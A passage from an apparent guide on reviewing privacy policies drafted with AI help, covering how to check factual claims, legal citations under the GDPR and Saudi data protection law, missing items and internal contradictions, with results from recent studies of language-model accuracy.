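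| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shop collects names, addresses and order history | The checkout form and the data inventory agree | Supported |
| It uses them to deliver purchases | The inventory lists delivery, but also marketing emails | Supported, but incomplete |
| The courier receives them | The contract and the delivery software agree | Supported |
| Nobody else receives them | A traffic recording includes order details going to an analytics company | Contradicted |
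| The shop keeps order records for 24 months | The code contains a deletion routine, but no log of it running | No evidence yet |

The word "only" creates the fourth claim, which is much harder to support than the third. A single contract can show that the courier receives the data, but to show that nobody else does, the reviewer has to search every route by which data could leave the shop, including exports that staff make by hand. Claims that use "never" or "all" require the same kind of search. General Motors' alleged statement that it sold no driving data is another such claim. If the search covered only the website, the reviewer needs to search further or limit the sentence to the website.

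No single type of evidence is enough for every claim. A contract sets out what a supplier is allowed to do with data, but the supplier may do something else. A traffic recording captures only what an app sends during the test, and neither it nor a scan of the app's code shows what happens to the data on the company's server. An interview can uncover a spreadsheet that no inventory lists, but people misremember. It makes sense to look for two kinds of evidence for claims that would do serious harm if false.

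The data inventory is usually the best place to start, and Article 30 of the GDPR requires many organisations to keep a similar record of their processing. Compiling such records takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Automated Extraction of Records of Processing Activities (RoPA) Using Hybrid RAG*, To, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote internal documents for 32 fictional Vietnamese organisations and had three language models extract items such as purposes, recipients and retention periods from them. The models' output contained between 50% and 55% of the text in the reference answers.

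That result may understate what the models can do. The system gave a model only eight passages for each query, about 19% of a document, so the model may not have received the passage it needed. The researchers did not measure how many of the extracted values were wrong. Even so, if an inventory omits a supplier, a policy that omits the same supplier will look correct, so a reviewer should not treat an automatically compiled inventory as independent evidence.

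If an agent gathers the evidence, the reviewer also needs to see where it looked. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and links the agent's claims to the files, commands and results behind them. The reviewer can then open the evidence without searching the agent's whole session, but still has to judge whether it proves the claim.

### If an agent can inspect the systems

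The argument about the two shops assumed a tool without access to a company's code, contracts and databases. An agent with that access could do much of the claim-by-claim check itself. It would probably check many technical facts better than a busy developer who relies on a supplier's documentation. It could run the app, record the traffic and compare the result with the draft every time the code changes. This is a good reason to use agents for checking, and it weakens the case for a general rule that a person must verify every sentence by hand.

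Published measurements of this kind of work are less encouraging, but also older. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, collected 1,951 examples of GDPR violations that people had identified in the code of 15 Android apps. They then tested how well 11 automated methods could identify the article each example violated. On whole files, the best method was an agent, whose first choice was correct 17.38% of the time. On single lines, the best language model was correct 61.60% of the time. Agents have become much better at software work since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current one would achieve.

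Reading a purpose from code is difficult however capable the model is. Ran and colleagues give the example of a line that could be reading a phone's device identifier for security or to track the user without consent. An agent can often settle the question by reading the surrounding code and the consent screens. But if the answer depends on what the marketing department does with the data afterwards, the agent has to find a record of that or ask someone.

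Some facts are not recorded, so an agent that finds no contract with a company cannot conclude that the company receives no data. The agent could interview staff by email, which would probably work well, but staff would still be involved as sources of evidence.

An agent that reads customer records is itself processing personal data. If it runs on another company's servers, the policy may have to mention that company as a recipient. Running a model on the organisation's own equipment avoids adding a recipient. To and colleagues found almost no difference in coverage between a model on a single local graphics card (55.06%) and one they used over the internet (55.25%).

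### Whether models identify missing facts

An agent can safely work alone only if it recognises when it lacks a fact. GPT-3.5 failed at this when it reported a representative that Moodle's policy did not mention. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on a related task, deciding whether a situation complies with the law when the description is incomplete.

The ContextLens method breaks the GDPR into separate provisions and asks a model whether a short description of a situation satisfies each one. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". Fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict, and the "not sure" answers form a list of missing facts. The researchers applied the method to 628 GDPR cases already labelled permitted or prohibited.

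Li and colleagues examined the lists of three models, which found missing facts in nearly every case, averaging between 4.9 and 7.5 per case depending on the model. Two graduate students with legal training checked a sample of 30 GDPR cases for each model and agreed with the models completely. But the three models agreed with each other only weakly (0.21 out of 1, after correction for chance). The students assessed the gaps that each model had listed, so their check does not show how many it had overlooked. Combining several models' lists would probably find more gaps, as Li and colleagues suggest, but it would not prove that none remained.

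Reporting more uncertainty did not always improve the verdicts. On the GDPR cases, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was correct 90.4% of the time when the researchers asked it directly for a verdict and 80.9% with ContextLens. A deliberately cautious rule that prohibits anything without a confirmed legal basis explains part of the fall, but not most of it. Accuracy rose only to 83.2% when the researchers excluded the cases with no clear basis either way. They also found that the model reasoned at length about ambiguous points without reaching a consistent view.

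One of their examples concerns a privacy policy. According to the description, Microsoft had updated its policy, told its users and left their rights unchanged. The correct label was "permitted", but Gemini 2.5 Flash found no evidence of consent and could not determine whether a contract made the processing necessary, so the rules returned "prohibited". The model had still identified a real gap, because the description did not give Microsoft's legal basis. The researchers recommend that a person examine any prohibition that results from uncertainty.

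The simplest lesson for drafting is to let the tool answer "not known" and to treat each such answer as a question for the organisation. A tool that must answer yes or no will sometimes guess when information is missing. Newer models than those in this study may produce better lists, but no model could have worked out Microsoft's legal basis from that description.

### Statements that record a decision

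Some statements in a policy record what the organisation has decided, so they cannot come from inspection alone. The clearest example is the purpose of processing, because deciding it is part of what makes an organisation the controller. An agent can discover that a shop sends order histories to an email service and infer, perhaps correctly, that the purpose is marketing. But the shop has to decide whether it wants to use the data that way and say so publicly.

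The legal basis stated in the draft also has to be checked. To rely on legitimate interests, the controller has to weigh its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses. If a language model writes "We rely on our legitimate interests" because the phrase is common, the draft describes a decision that nobody made. A model can set out the considerations and recommend an answer, but someone with authority to commit the organisation has to accept it. The evidence to attach is a dated record of who made the decision and why.

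A reviewer has to check both that someone made the decision stated in the policy and that the systems follow it. If the shop's director approves a retention period of 24 months but the database keeps everything, the policy contains a factual error. Statements of purpose also contain factual claims that software can test. *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* cites the tool PurPliance, whose developers compared apps' stated purposes with their behaviour and found frequent mismatches.

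Retention periods often need both checks at once. If the written schedule and the code give different periods, the right one depends on how long the shop needs the records for tax, refunds or legal claims, and on how much risk it accepts by keeping them. The organisation can settle many such cases in advance with a general rule, such as deleting every record as soon as tax law allows, and have software apply it. The person who approves the rule then makes the decision, so they should know which records it covers.

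## Checking the draft against the law

A policy can describe an organisation's systems accurately and still misstate the law. Legal statements are in one respect easier to check than descriptions of systems, because the evidence is a public text. But after finding an article on the right topic, the reviewer still has to establish that it is in force, applies to this organisation and supports the sentence in the draft.

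Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge legal language models by a standard they call legal warrant. A claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the circumstances, is current on the relevant date and has the legal status the text gives it. In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A rule with a 30-day limit exists, and a model could quote it correctly, but the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who relied on the first rule might give up on day 31, when they still had four weeks to appeal.

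The same kinds of mistake can occur in a privacy policy. The sentences below are invented.

| Legal error | Sentence in the draft | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented provision | "Article 104 of the GDPR entitles you to compensation." | The GDPR has 99 articles; compensation is in Article 82. |
| Rule no longer in force | "We send data to the United States under the Privacy Shield." | The EU's highest court struck down this transfer scheme in 2020. |
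| Another jurisdiction's rule | "You may complain to the UK's Information Commissioner" (from a shop that operates only in Saudi Arabia). | The Saudi data authority handles these complaints. |
| Duty attached to the wrong recipient | "The GDPR requires us to tell you about a breach within 72 hours." | The 72-hour limit is for telling the regulator. |
| Real source that does not support the claim | "Article 20 of the GDPR lets you move all the data we hold about you." | Article 20 covers only data the person provided, and only where the processing is automated and relies on consent or a contract. |

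Some published policies refer to the wrong country's authority. Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, studied 100 shopping sites operating in Saudi Arabia. Thirteen of the policies mentioned taking an unresolved complaint to a data authority, and three of those referred to one outside the country.

### A test on the GDPR and Saudi law

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) measures how often language models name the wrong article of a data protection law. The test covers the GDPR, which websites discuss at great length, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43 articles and came fully into force in 2024. It has 120 questions, 60 on each law, and each question is written in both Arabic and English.

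For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a matter, such as the erasure of data. Another 18 ask the model to confirm that an article covers a given subject, and half of these name the wrong article. The last 18 are trick questions about provisions that do not exist. The instructions always allowed the model to answer that there was no such article or that it was unsure.

In July 2026 Alrajeh put the questions to three models that are free to use. Two, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The third was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. All three answered without access to the laws. Usage limits on the free services cut the planned 720 answers to 372.

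| Model | Answers collected (of 240) | Correct article, GDPR | Correct article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% |

The percentages cover only the direct questions. The language of the question made little difference, so a Saudi company would gain little by asking in English. A company that operates in both Europe and Saudi Arabia could get a draft with correct citations in its European section and mostly wrong ones in its Saudi section.

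The wrong citations were also plausible, so a reviewer would have to open the law to notice them. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was to be off by one article.

The models' stated confidence was no help either. Alrajeh had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and 91% of the fabricated citations were rated 0.8 or higher. The average rating was 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. An organisation that sent only low-confidence citations to a lawyer would therefore publish most of the false ones. Asking a model to confirm a citation is also risky, because the models accepted a wrong pairing of article and subject in 19% of 52 answers.

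### Repealed articles and implementing regulations

Two of the traps involve details of legislation that a drafter can easily miss. A 2023 amendment repealed Article 32 of the Saudi law, so anything a model attributes to that article is false. The models attributed content to it in two of four answers.

The other trap depends on the difference between a statute and the regulations that implement it. Saudi Arabia's statute leaves many practical details to a separate implementing regulation, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. If someone asks which article of the statute sets that deadline, the correct answer is that none does. In six of nine answers to questions of this type, the models named an article anyway. A policy with this error would state a real deadline but cite the wrong law for it. Anyone who checked only the statute for amendments would miss a change to the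 deadline.

Nine and four answers are too few to estimate how often models make these mistakes. In the wider set of traps, which gives a firmer result, 89% of the models' answers on the GDPR and 50% of those on the Saudi law correctly indicated that no article existed.

The study has other limits. Only one researcher checked the answer key, and Gemini's 40% comes from a small part of its planned run. The study also tested free models without giving them the text of the law. Some small firms will use them this way, but a drafting tool can use a stronger model and include the text.

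### Stronger models and better sources

There appears to be no comparable test of the newest models on data protection law, but there is one on Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions from Thai court decisions and graded the answers out of 10 with the marking scheme for Thailand's bar examination. Nemotron 3 Super, which Alrajeh also tested, scored 2.05 from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 and invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory, while a smaller Nemotron model invented 44% of its citations. The best models have almost stopped inventing provisions, even in a legal system much less prominent online than the EU's.

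The models still often choose different provisions from the court. With a tool for searching the law, the commercial models found between 69% and 88% of the sections that the court had relied on, but only 36% to 61% of the sections they cited were among the court's. Some of the extra citations were probably relevant, since related sections can apply to the same facts, but someone reviewing a privacy policy would have to check each one.

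A draft can also cite the correct article number but rely on an outdated version of the rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the right sections, sometimes in the version in force at the time of the case and sometimes in today's version. Where an amendment had changed the rule, using today's version lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10. Citation accuracy fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so software that checked only the section numbers would have missed most of the decline.

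For a privacy policy, the usual danger is the reverse, that the model applies the old rule. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 115 questions about German provisions that changed after the models' training data ended. One question concerns a tenant who objects by email to the end of a lease. An emailed objection has been valid since January 2025, but the earlier rule required a signed letter. The table gives the share of answers that applied the right version of the law.

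| Model | From memory | With web search | With dated statute texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 17% | 73–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5% | 56% | 70–71% |

When working from memory, GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, although it could have responded that it lacked the information. Both models are now old, and newer ones have been trained on more recent law, but every model's training data ends at some date. The best results came from software that took the date from the question and gave the model only the provisions in force on that date. A drafting tool can do the same with the policy's publication date.

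Even with retrieval, someone has to check the output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. It also cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1, in which the rate of false citations did not fall steadily. The Thai results cover later models and are much better, but they show that the rate depends heavily on the model. An organisation should therefore know which model its drafting tool uses.

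### The 72-hour sentence

A tool with fixed rules can also make legal errors, as PPGen did in its clause about telling Moodle's users of a breach within 72 hours. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues explain that PPGen added the clause because Moodle's own policy did not mention breach notices.

The relevant provisions are Articles 33 and 34 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which set out two separate duties.

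| | Article 33 | Article 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the controller must tell | The supervisory authority | The affected people |
| When the duty applies | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | If the breach is likely to put them at high risk |
| Time limit | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach | Without undue delay |
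| Exceptions and late notices | A later notice must give reasons for the delay | No notice is necessary if, for example, encryption made the data unreadable |

PPGen's clause combines the recipient in Article 34 with the deadline in Article 33 but leaves out the conditions in both, so it can be too strict or too lenient. If a thief takes a properly encrypted laptop, the shop may not have to tell its customers. If someone posts customers' bank details online, the shop may have to warn them the same day, and waiting until just before the 72-hour deadline could break the law.

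The clause also equates leaving a requirement out of a policy with failing to meet it in practice. Moodle may report breaches promptly without describing the procedure in its policy.

Software that looks up cited articles would not have caught this error, because the clause cites only "the GDPR", without an article number. A search for the number might not have helped either, since the UK publishes its own version of the provision as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679, Article 33* (2016), under which the controller reports to the UK's regulator. The deadline may also change. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a European Commission proposal to extend it to 96 hours, but the amendments are still under negotiation, so a draft that gives 96 hours today would be wrong.

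An error in a fixed rule recurs in every draft that triggers the rule, but it is easy to correct. A lawyer who reads PPGen's non-compliance clauses once can fix them for every later user. A language model, however, may word the same duty differently each time, so approving one draft does not show that the next is correct.

### When people and models read a requirement differently

Official wording can be read in more than one way. Alashwali and Alhuzali asked four questions about each of the 91 privacy policies they found on Saudi shopping sites. Two researchers answered separately, compared their answers and resolved their disagreements. They then asked GPT-5 the same questions.

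| Does the policy state... | Agreement between GPT-5 and the researchers |
|---|---|
| how long the business keeps data? | 96% |
| a right to have data destroyed? | 92% |
| a way to complain? | 81% |
| a right to a copy of the data? | 58% |

The researchers and GPT-5 agreed on 82% of the answers overall. The Saudi rules give people the right to a copy "in a readable and clear format", and the question about copies repeated those words. The researchers accepted any policy that offered a copy, but GPT-5 often did not count a policy that left out the format, which accounts for 31 of the 38 disagreements on this question. A regulator could adopt either the researchers' reading, which follows the purpose of the right, or GPT-5's, which follows the wording. A drafter can avoid the problem by including the phrase, provided the shop can supply such a copy.

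In another six cases, GPT-5 accepted a right of "access" or "portability" as a right to a copy. Under the GDPR, access includes a copy. The Saudi implementing regulation puts access and copies in separate articles, so the researchers did not accept one as the other. The experiment may have caused some of this confusion, because the researchers gave GPT-5 the policy and the question but not the Saudi law, and told it not to use outside knowledge.

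The researchers attributed four of the 66 disagreements across all four questions to their own mistakes, such as overlooking a retention period in an introductory paragraph, and two to mistakes by GPT-5. They attributed the other 60 to GPT-5 being stricter or more lenient than they were. The 82% is therefore not an accuracy score for GPT-5. The researchers specialise in privacy and cybersecurity, so their answers are not authoritative on Saudi law either. When a reviewer and a model disagree about a requirement, someone with legal knowledge should decide how to interpret it and record why, so that the next reviewer does not have to resolve the same question again.

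### Checking a legal statement step by step

The reviewer first has to find the legal statements, including those without citations. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest asking whether a reader might act differently if the statement were false. Sentences about rights, deadlines and complaints meet this test, unlike "We take your privacy seriously."

1. **Open the official text.** For the GDPR this is the version in the EU's Official Journal. The European Union's consolidated text, which incorporates later corrections, is easier to use but carries a notice that it has no legal effect. Where a country has implementing regulations, the reviewer needs those as well as the statute. Guidance such as the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022), from the board of EU data protection regulators, helps to explain a duty but is not the law itself.
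2. **Confirm the version and the jurisdiction.** The reviewer checks whether the provision is in force, whether anyone has amended or corrected it, and whether it applies to this organisation and its customers.
3. **Confirm that the provision supports the sentence.** The reviewer compares who owes the duty, to whom, by when and under what conditions, and reads the neighbouring paragraphs for exceptions.

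The second step can be harder than it looks. Alashwali and Alhuzali downloaded the Saudi implementing regulation in April and August 2025 and found that the text had changed, although neither copy had a date or version number. Reviewers would therefore do well to save a dated copy of the text they used. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) notes that a later law can replace an earlier one without expressly repealing it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) adds that an old version may still govern events before a change. That seldom affects a privacy policy, which describes current practice, but it can matter in a compliance document about a past breach.

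Reviewers should not ask a model to work out the current text of a law from a list of amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

For the third step, Taranukhin and Shwartz offer labels that a reviewer can write beside each sentence. They include direct support, partial support, contradiction and "no address", which means the source covers the topic but not the claim. The Article 20 sentence in the first table has partial support and needs the missing conditions added. The shop can give the 72-hour sentence a new deadline or delete it. It could also promise its customers a notice within 72 hours, as long as it can keep the promise and does not present it as the legal rule.

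| Task | What software can do | What needs legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Find legal statements | List sentences that mention rights, duties, deadlines or laws | Decide whether an unclear sentence states a legal duty or a voluntary promise |
| Open the official text | Show the cited provision beside the sentence | Decide which laws and regulations are relevant |
| Confirm version and jurisdiction | Compare the citation with a dated database and flag repeals and amendments | Decide which country's law applies and whether a newer law has displaced an older one |
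| Confirm support | Flag a different recipient, deadline or condition | Decide what open terms mean in this case and which reading to adopt |

Alrajeh suggests that software compare every cited article with the official text before showing it to the user, and expects this to expose nearly all fabrications with negligible overhead. The comparison has to include the article's content, because many of the wrong citations in the test pointed to articles that exist, and a program that checked only article numbers would have passed them.

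Models can also do part of the content check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested how well agents find false citations to court decisions. All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. Stronger models such as GPT-5 also found more than 80% of misquotations and misdescribed rulings, while weaker ones found about half. None could reliably detect wrong page references, mainly because the page numbers are often available only in paid databases. Statutes are usually free to read, so citations to them should be easier to check.

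In the Thai test, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers when given the right sections of the law. A strong model with the official text is therefore useful for a first check, and it will probably detect that PPGen's clause names the wrong recipient. It can also suggest what "without undue delay" requires of a shop that discovers a breach late on a Friday. But the GDPR sets no deadline in hours for telling customers, so someone with legal knowledge has to decide whether the suggestion is sound.

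## Finding what is missing, vague or contradictory

The checks on facts and on law both start from a sentence in the draft, so neither will find a missing one. If a shop's draft leaves out the right to complain to a regulator, the section on rights still reads smoothly, even the second time. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to remember everything the law requires and compare it with the whole document. This is difficult because policies are long. The 200 app policies in Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies using Large Language Models*, averaged about 100 passages and 126 separate disclosures.

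With a list of required items, the reviewer can check the draft for one item at a time, such as the retention period. The list has to come from outside the draft, because a list compiled from the draft will have the same gaps. Researchers have published several such lists. Cory and colleagues derived 21 requirements from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, and Xie and colleagues identified 34 clauses in ten laws. *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies as Well as Lawyers?* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025) uses 64 items, which also cover matters such as dispute resolution and changes to the contract. Someone still has to decide which laws apply, since a shop that sells only in Ireland does not need California's clauses.

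### How a completeness criterion works

Many items are compulsory only in some circumstances, so a plain list produces false alarms. In *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies*, Amaral, Abualhaija and colleagues (2021) worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters to write 23 completeness criteria for the GDPR. Each criterion pairs a condition with an item that the policy must or should contain when the condition holds. Sangaroonsilp and colleagues later used the same criteria to score PPGen.

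Some criteria apply to every policy. Others depend on something in the text, and several depend on facts that policies often leave out. For these, the researchers wrote a short questionnaire about whether the organisation will send data outside Europe, whether anyone else will receive the data, what the organisation's core activities are, where it operates, and whether it collects data from the people concerned or from elsewhere. They recommend that the person answering have legal expertise and know the company well.

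Here is an invented draft for a small bookshop:

> Quayside Books Ltd, 12 Harbour Street, Galway, runs this shop. We use your name, address and order history to deliver your orders. If you agree, we also use your email address to send you offers. We keep your data while your account is active. You may ask to see, correct or restrict the use of your data, and you may complain to the Data Protection Commission.

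| Condition | Required item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | How long the shop keeps data, or how it decides | Present |
| The policy relies on consent | Rights to erasure, objection and portability, and to withdraw consent | All four missing |
| The shop sends personal data outside Europe | A statement about the transfer | Unknown from the text |

The words "If you agree" trigger the criterion on consent. The draft mentions no transfer outside Europe, which is correct if there is none. Suppose the shop's newsletter service stores email addresses in the United States. If the owner knows this and answers yes to the question about transfers, the software reports the omission. Once the owner adds a sentence about the transfer, a further criterion requires the policy to state the legal safeguard for it. If the owner doesn't know and answers no, the software skips both criteria and reports nothing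 missing.

A condition that the software reads from the text can fail in the same way. If the draft did not mention the offers, the software would skip the criterion on consent, even though the shop relies on consent. It is therefore safer to answer every condition from what the organisation does, even when the draft appears to answer it.

The criteria also reflect one reading of the law. Amaral and colleagues require a policy to mention the right to erasure only if it relies on consent. But Article 13(2)(b) lists the right without that condition, as do Cory and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. A lawyer should check the criteria before an organisation adopts them, because a mistake in them will affect every draft.

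Suppose the owner of Quayside Books adds the missing rights, the transfer and its safeguard. The draft now passes all these criteria, but its statement that the shop keeps data while an account is active is false, because the shop has never deleted a closed account. Amaral and colleagues call a policy that passes "complete" rather than "compliant" because their method detects only whether information is present. Checking for completeness can also introduce factual errors. If someone asks a language model to clear a warning about retention, it will probably write a plausible period, and the warning will disappear even if the period is wrong.

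### How accurately software finds missing items

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these checks as an F1 score, which combines the share of the software's findings that are correct with the share of the real items it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Researchers | Task | Who made the reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amaral and colleagues | Find violations of the 23 criteria in 48 investment-fund policies | Mostly outside annotators, otherwise the researchers | 300 of 334 found, with 23 false alarms |
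| Xie and colleagues | Decide whether a passage contains a given clause, for 34 clauses | Three annotators per passage for about half the clauses, the researchers for the rest | Average F1 of 0.94, lowest 0.84 |
| Cory and colleagues | Mark the words in 200 app policies that address any of 21 requirements | Six experts, who corrected labels from a language model | Best F1 of 0.73 for the requirement and 0.59 for the exact words |
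| *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* | Find Article 13 items in ten app policies | The researchers | Best F1 of 0.94, against 0.48 for an older tool |

The different tasks explain much of the variation. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, short passages and asked about one clause at a time. About half the passages contained the clause. Cory and colleagues had eight models look for all 21 requirements at once. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.86 for the controller's contact details, but no model scored above 0.39 for retention periods. Part of that low score reflects disagreement over where a phrase begins and ends. More worrying for a reviewer, the models confused the controller's contact details with the data protection officer's, and purposes with legal bases.

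An average can also leave out the hardest items. Xie and colleagues did not test whether a policy states the legitimate interests behind the processing, because they considered that clause too ambiguous. Their perfect scores for notices that a business sells sensitive or biometric data rest on seven positive examples for sensitive data and one for biometric data. The experts who labeled the data for Cory and colleagues started from a model's output, so they may have overlooked some of what it missed.

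Software that does well on single passages can still miss an omission in a whole policy. Xie and colleagues found that Llama often missed clauses when they gave it a complete document, so they split policies into passages of at most 1,000 tokens. But if the software counts a clause as present whenever any passage seems to contain it, an error on one passage can hide an omission. Suppose a policy of 50 passages lacks a required clause, and the software has an independent 2% chance of wrongly detecting that clause in each passage. The chance that it reports the clause as present is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The reviewer can guard against this by having the software quote the sentence it matched to each requirement and checking that the sentence meets the requirement.

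The quotation also lets a reviewer check whether the software has credited the policy with more than it makes clear. In *A Systematic Evaluation*, published in July 2026, the models identified a right of access in a sentence about verifying people's identity before giving them their data. The researchers count this as an advantage over the older tool, which missed it. But someone drafting a policy has reason to rewrite such a sentence, because customers may not realise that it gives them a right.

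The same researchers also set a more detailed task, which covered Articles 13 and 14 and separated compulsory items from conditional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 when its instructions defined these categories, while an older tool scored 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older tool when given only a short instruction. Current models probably need less help, but an organisation that has already agreed its criteria has no reason to leave them out of the instructions.

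### Contradictions inside a policy

A draft can contain every required item and still give conflicting answers to the same question several pages apart. Software finds such contradictions much less reliably than missing items. *A Systematic Evaluation* tested PolicyLint, an older tool that looks for pairs such as "we collect X" and "we do not collect X", on ten policies. The tool reported five contradictions, all false alarms. The researchers then ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each once with a short instruction and once with a detailed one, and got 120 reports in total. Two of the researchers checked the reports, counted borderline cases as false alarms, and accepted 18 contradictions as real.

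One contradiction was in TikTok's policy, which said that the company did not share personal information for a type of targeted advertising, but also that it shared information with business partners for purposes including advertising. WhatsApp's policy caused a false alarm by naming an Irish company as the provider for EU users and directing privacy questions to an American one.

GPT-5.2 gave the most reliable reports when given a precise definition of a contradiction, but only 26.3% of them were correct. That is tolerable for a single draft, since this run produced about two reports per policy and a reviewer can dismiss a false one quickly. Missed contradictions are a bigger problem, because 15 of the 18 real ones turned up in only one of the four runs. A reviewer who relied on any single run would have missed most of them.

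Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for subtler contradictions, where a policy makes a promise and elsewhere describes a practice that undermines it, even if both statements could be literally true. Three language models split each policy into short statements and labelled them as commitments or practices. Software paired the commitments with the practices and discarded most of the pairs, and a panel of three models voted on the rest. For 123 policies from January 2026, the panel judged 293 pairs and confirmed 32 contradictions in 15 policies (12.2%). In Walmart's policy, the panel judged that a promise not to give text-message consent data to third parties for their marketing conflicted with a statement that the company discloses all categories of personal information to certain third parties.

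No independent privacy expert has validated these verdicts. Brackin, who has a commercial interest in such technology, reviewed the confirmed pairs alone and found none that were clearly wrong. A repeat in August 2026 with different models on the panel gave a similar rate, 13.0%. The rate rose to 20.3% when the panel also judged pairs that the original filter would have removed. The method seems to give stable results, but agreement between two panels of models does not show that either is right.

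Brackin suggests, but did not measure, that many contradictions arise as policies grow. For example, a company adds "We do not sell your personal information" to comply with California law and leaves an older paragraph about advertising partners unchanged. A drafting tool that combines clauses from several sources could easily produce the same kind of conflict. The reviewer can look for these conflicts by reading all the sentences about the same data or recipient together, starting with any that contain "not", "never", "only" or "all".

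### "May share", and practices that do not exist

Brackin's panel had instructions not to count a practice as a contradiction if hedged wording in the commitment permits it. "We may share your data with partners" is compatible with almost any behaviour, so a draft full of such sentences can pass a check for contradictions even though customers learn very little from it. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* reports on a study that found this wording throughout the policies of language model providers. A model is likely to repeat it in a draft unless someone supplies the facts about what the organisation does, which determine the right replacement.

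| What the bookshop does | Exact wording |
|---|---|
| Gives every customer's address to its courier | "We give your name and address to our courier." |
| Sends data only in certain cases | "If you ask to pay by invoice, we send your name and address to a credit agency." |
| Sends nothing now but may do so later | No sentence yet; the shop updates the policy before it starts. |

Vague wording lets a business change suppliers or practices without making its policy false. Brackin cites earlier research that found companies using ambiguity to keep this flexibility. But Article 12 of the GDPR requires clear and plain language, and a reader told that a company "may" share data cannot tell whether it does. The research Brackin cites sorts vague wording into four groups: conditions ("as necessary"), generalisations ("generally"), words of possibility ("may") and unspecified quantities ("some").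 Software can highlight all of these in seconds, but someone who knows what the company does with the data has to replace them.

Over-inclusion, the opposite of omission, occurs when a draft declares practices that the organisation does not have, as when a bookshop's policy mentions health data and precise location. This often happens because someone ticks every box to be safe, or because a model copies what similar businesses publish. ChatGPT's draft for Moodle, which listed indirect sources of data, was an example. Completeness criteria do not detect over-inclusion because they test only for missing items. Studies that count the undeclared data an app sends do not detect it either.

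An over-inclusive policy is still inaccurate. Customers may refuse a service because of data collection that never happens, or overlook the real collection among the false entries. To find these errors, the reviewer reverses the completeness check and looks in the data inventory for an entry matching each type of data, purpose and recipient in the draft. If there is no match, either the draft or the inventory is wrong. Software can list the items in the draft, provided it distinguishes "we collect your location" from "we do not collect your location". Cory and colleagues used labels that make this distinction.

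### Longer policies for machine readers

Pałka and colleagues (2025), in *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers*, propose writing long, exact policies instead of the short ones usually recommended, which tend to be vague. They argue that organisations have had to choose between a policy people can read and one that describes precisely how they process data. If a language model can find the answer to a customer's question in a very long document, organisations no longer have to choose. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 on policies written this way and, based on the results, argue that the law should require such policies.

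Replacing vague statements with exact ones would make each sentence easier to check. "We send your email address to our newsletter service in the United States" is either true or false, while "We may share data with partners" is hard to test. But the policy would need many more sentences. If each statement has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole policy is free of errors falls from 90% with 100 statements to 37% with 1,000. Exact statements also go out of date sooner, for example when a shop changes its newsletter service. Reviewing such a policy by hand would be impractical, so the organisation would probably have to generate most of it from a well-kept data inventory and concentrate the review on the inventory.

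Article 12 still requires controllers to inform people concisely, so for now an organisation that adopted the proposal would also need a short version. The reviewer would have to check that the two versions agree and test whether common models answer customers' questions correctly from the long one, since a model that misses an exception can answer wrongly even when the policy is accurate.

### Can a second model replace the reviewer?

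A second language model can take over much of the searching. With a sound list of criteria and correct answers to the conditions, it will find most missing items. It can also compare every sentence with every other, which few people have the patience to do. Brackin's main run cost only about $8 for 123 policies, whereas the experts in the study by Cory and colleagues each needed about 15 minutes to review one policy, and two of them reviewed every policy.

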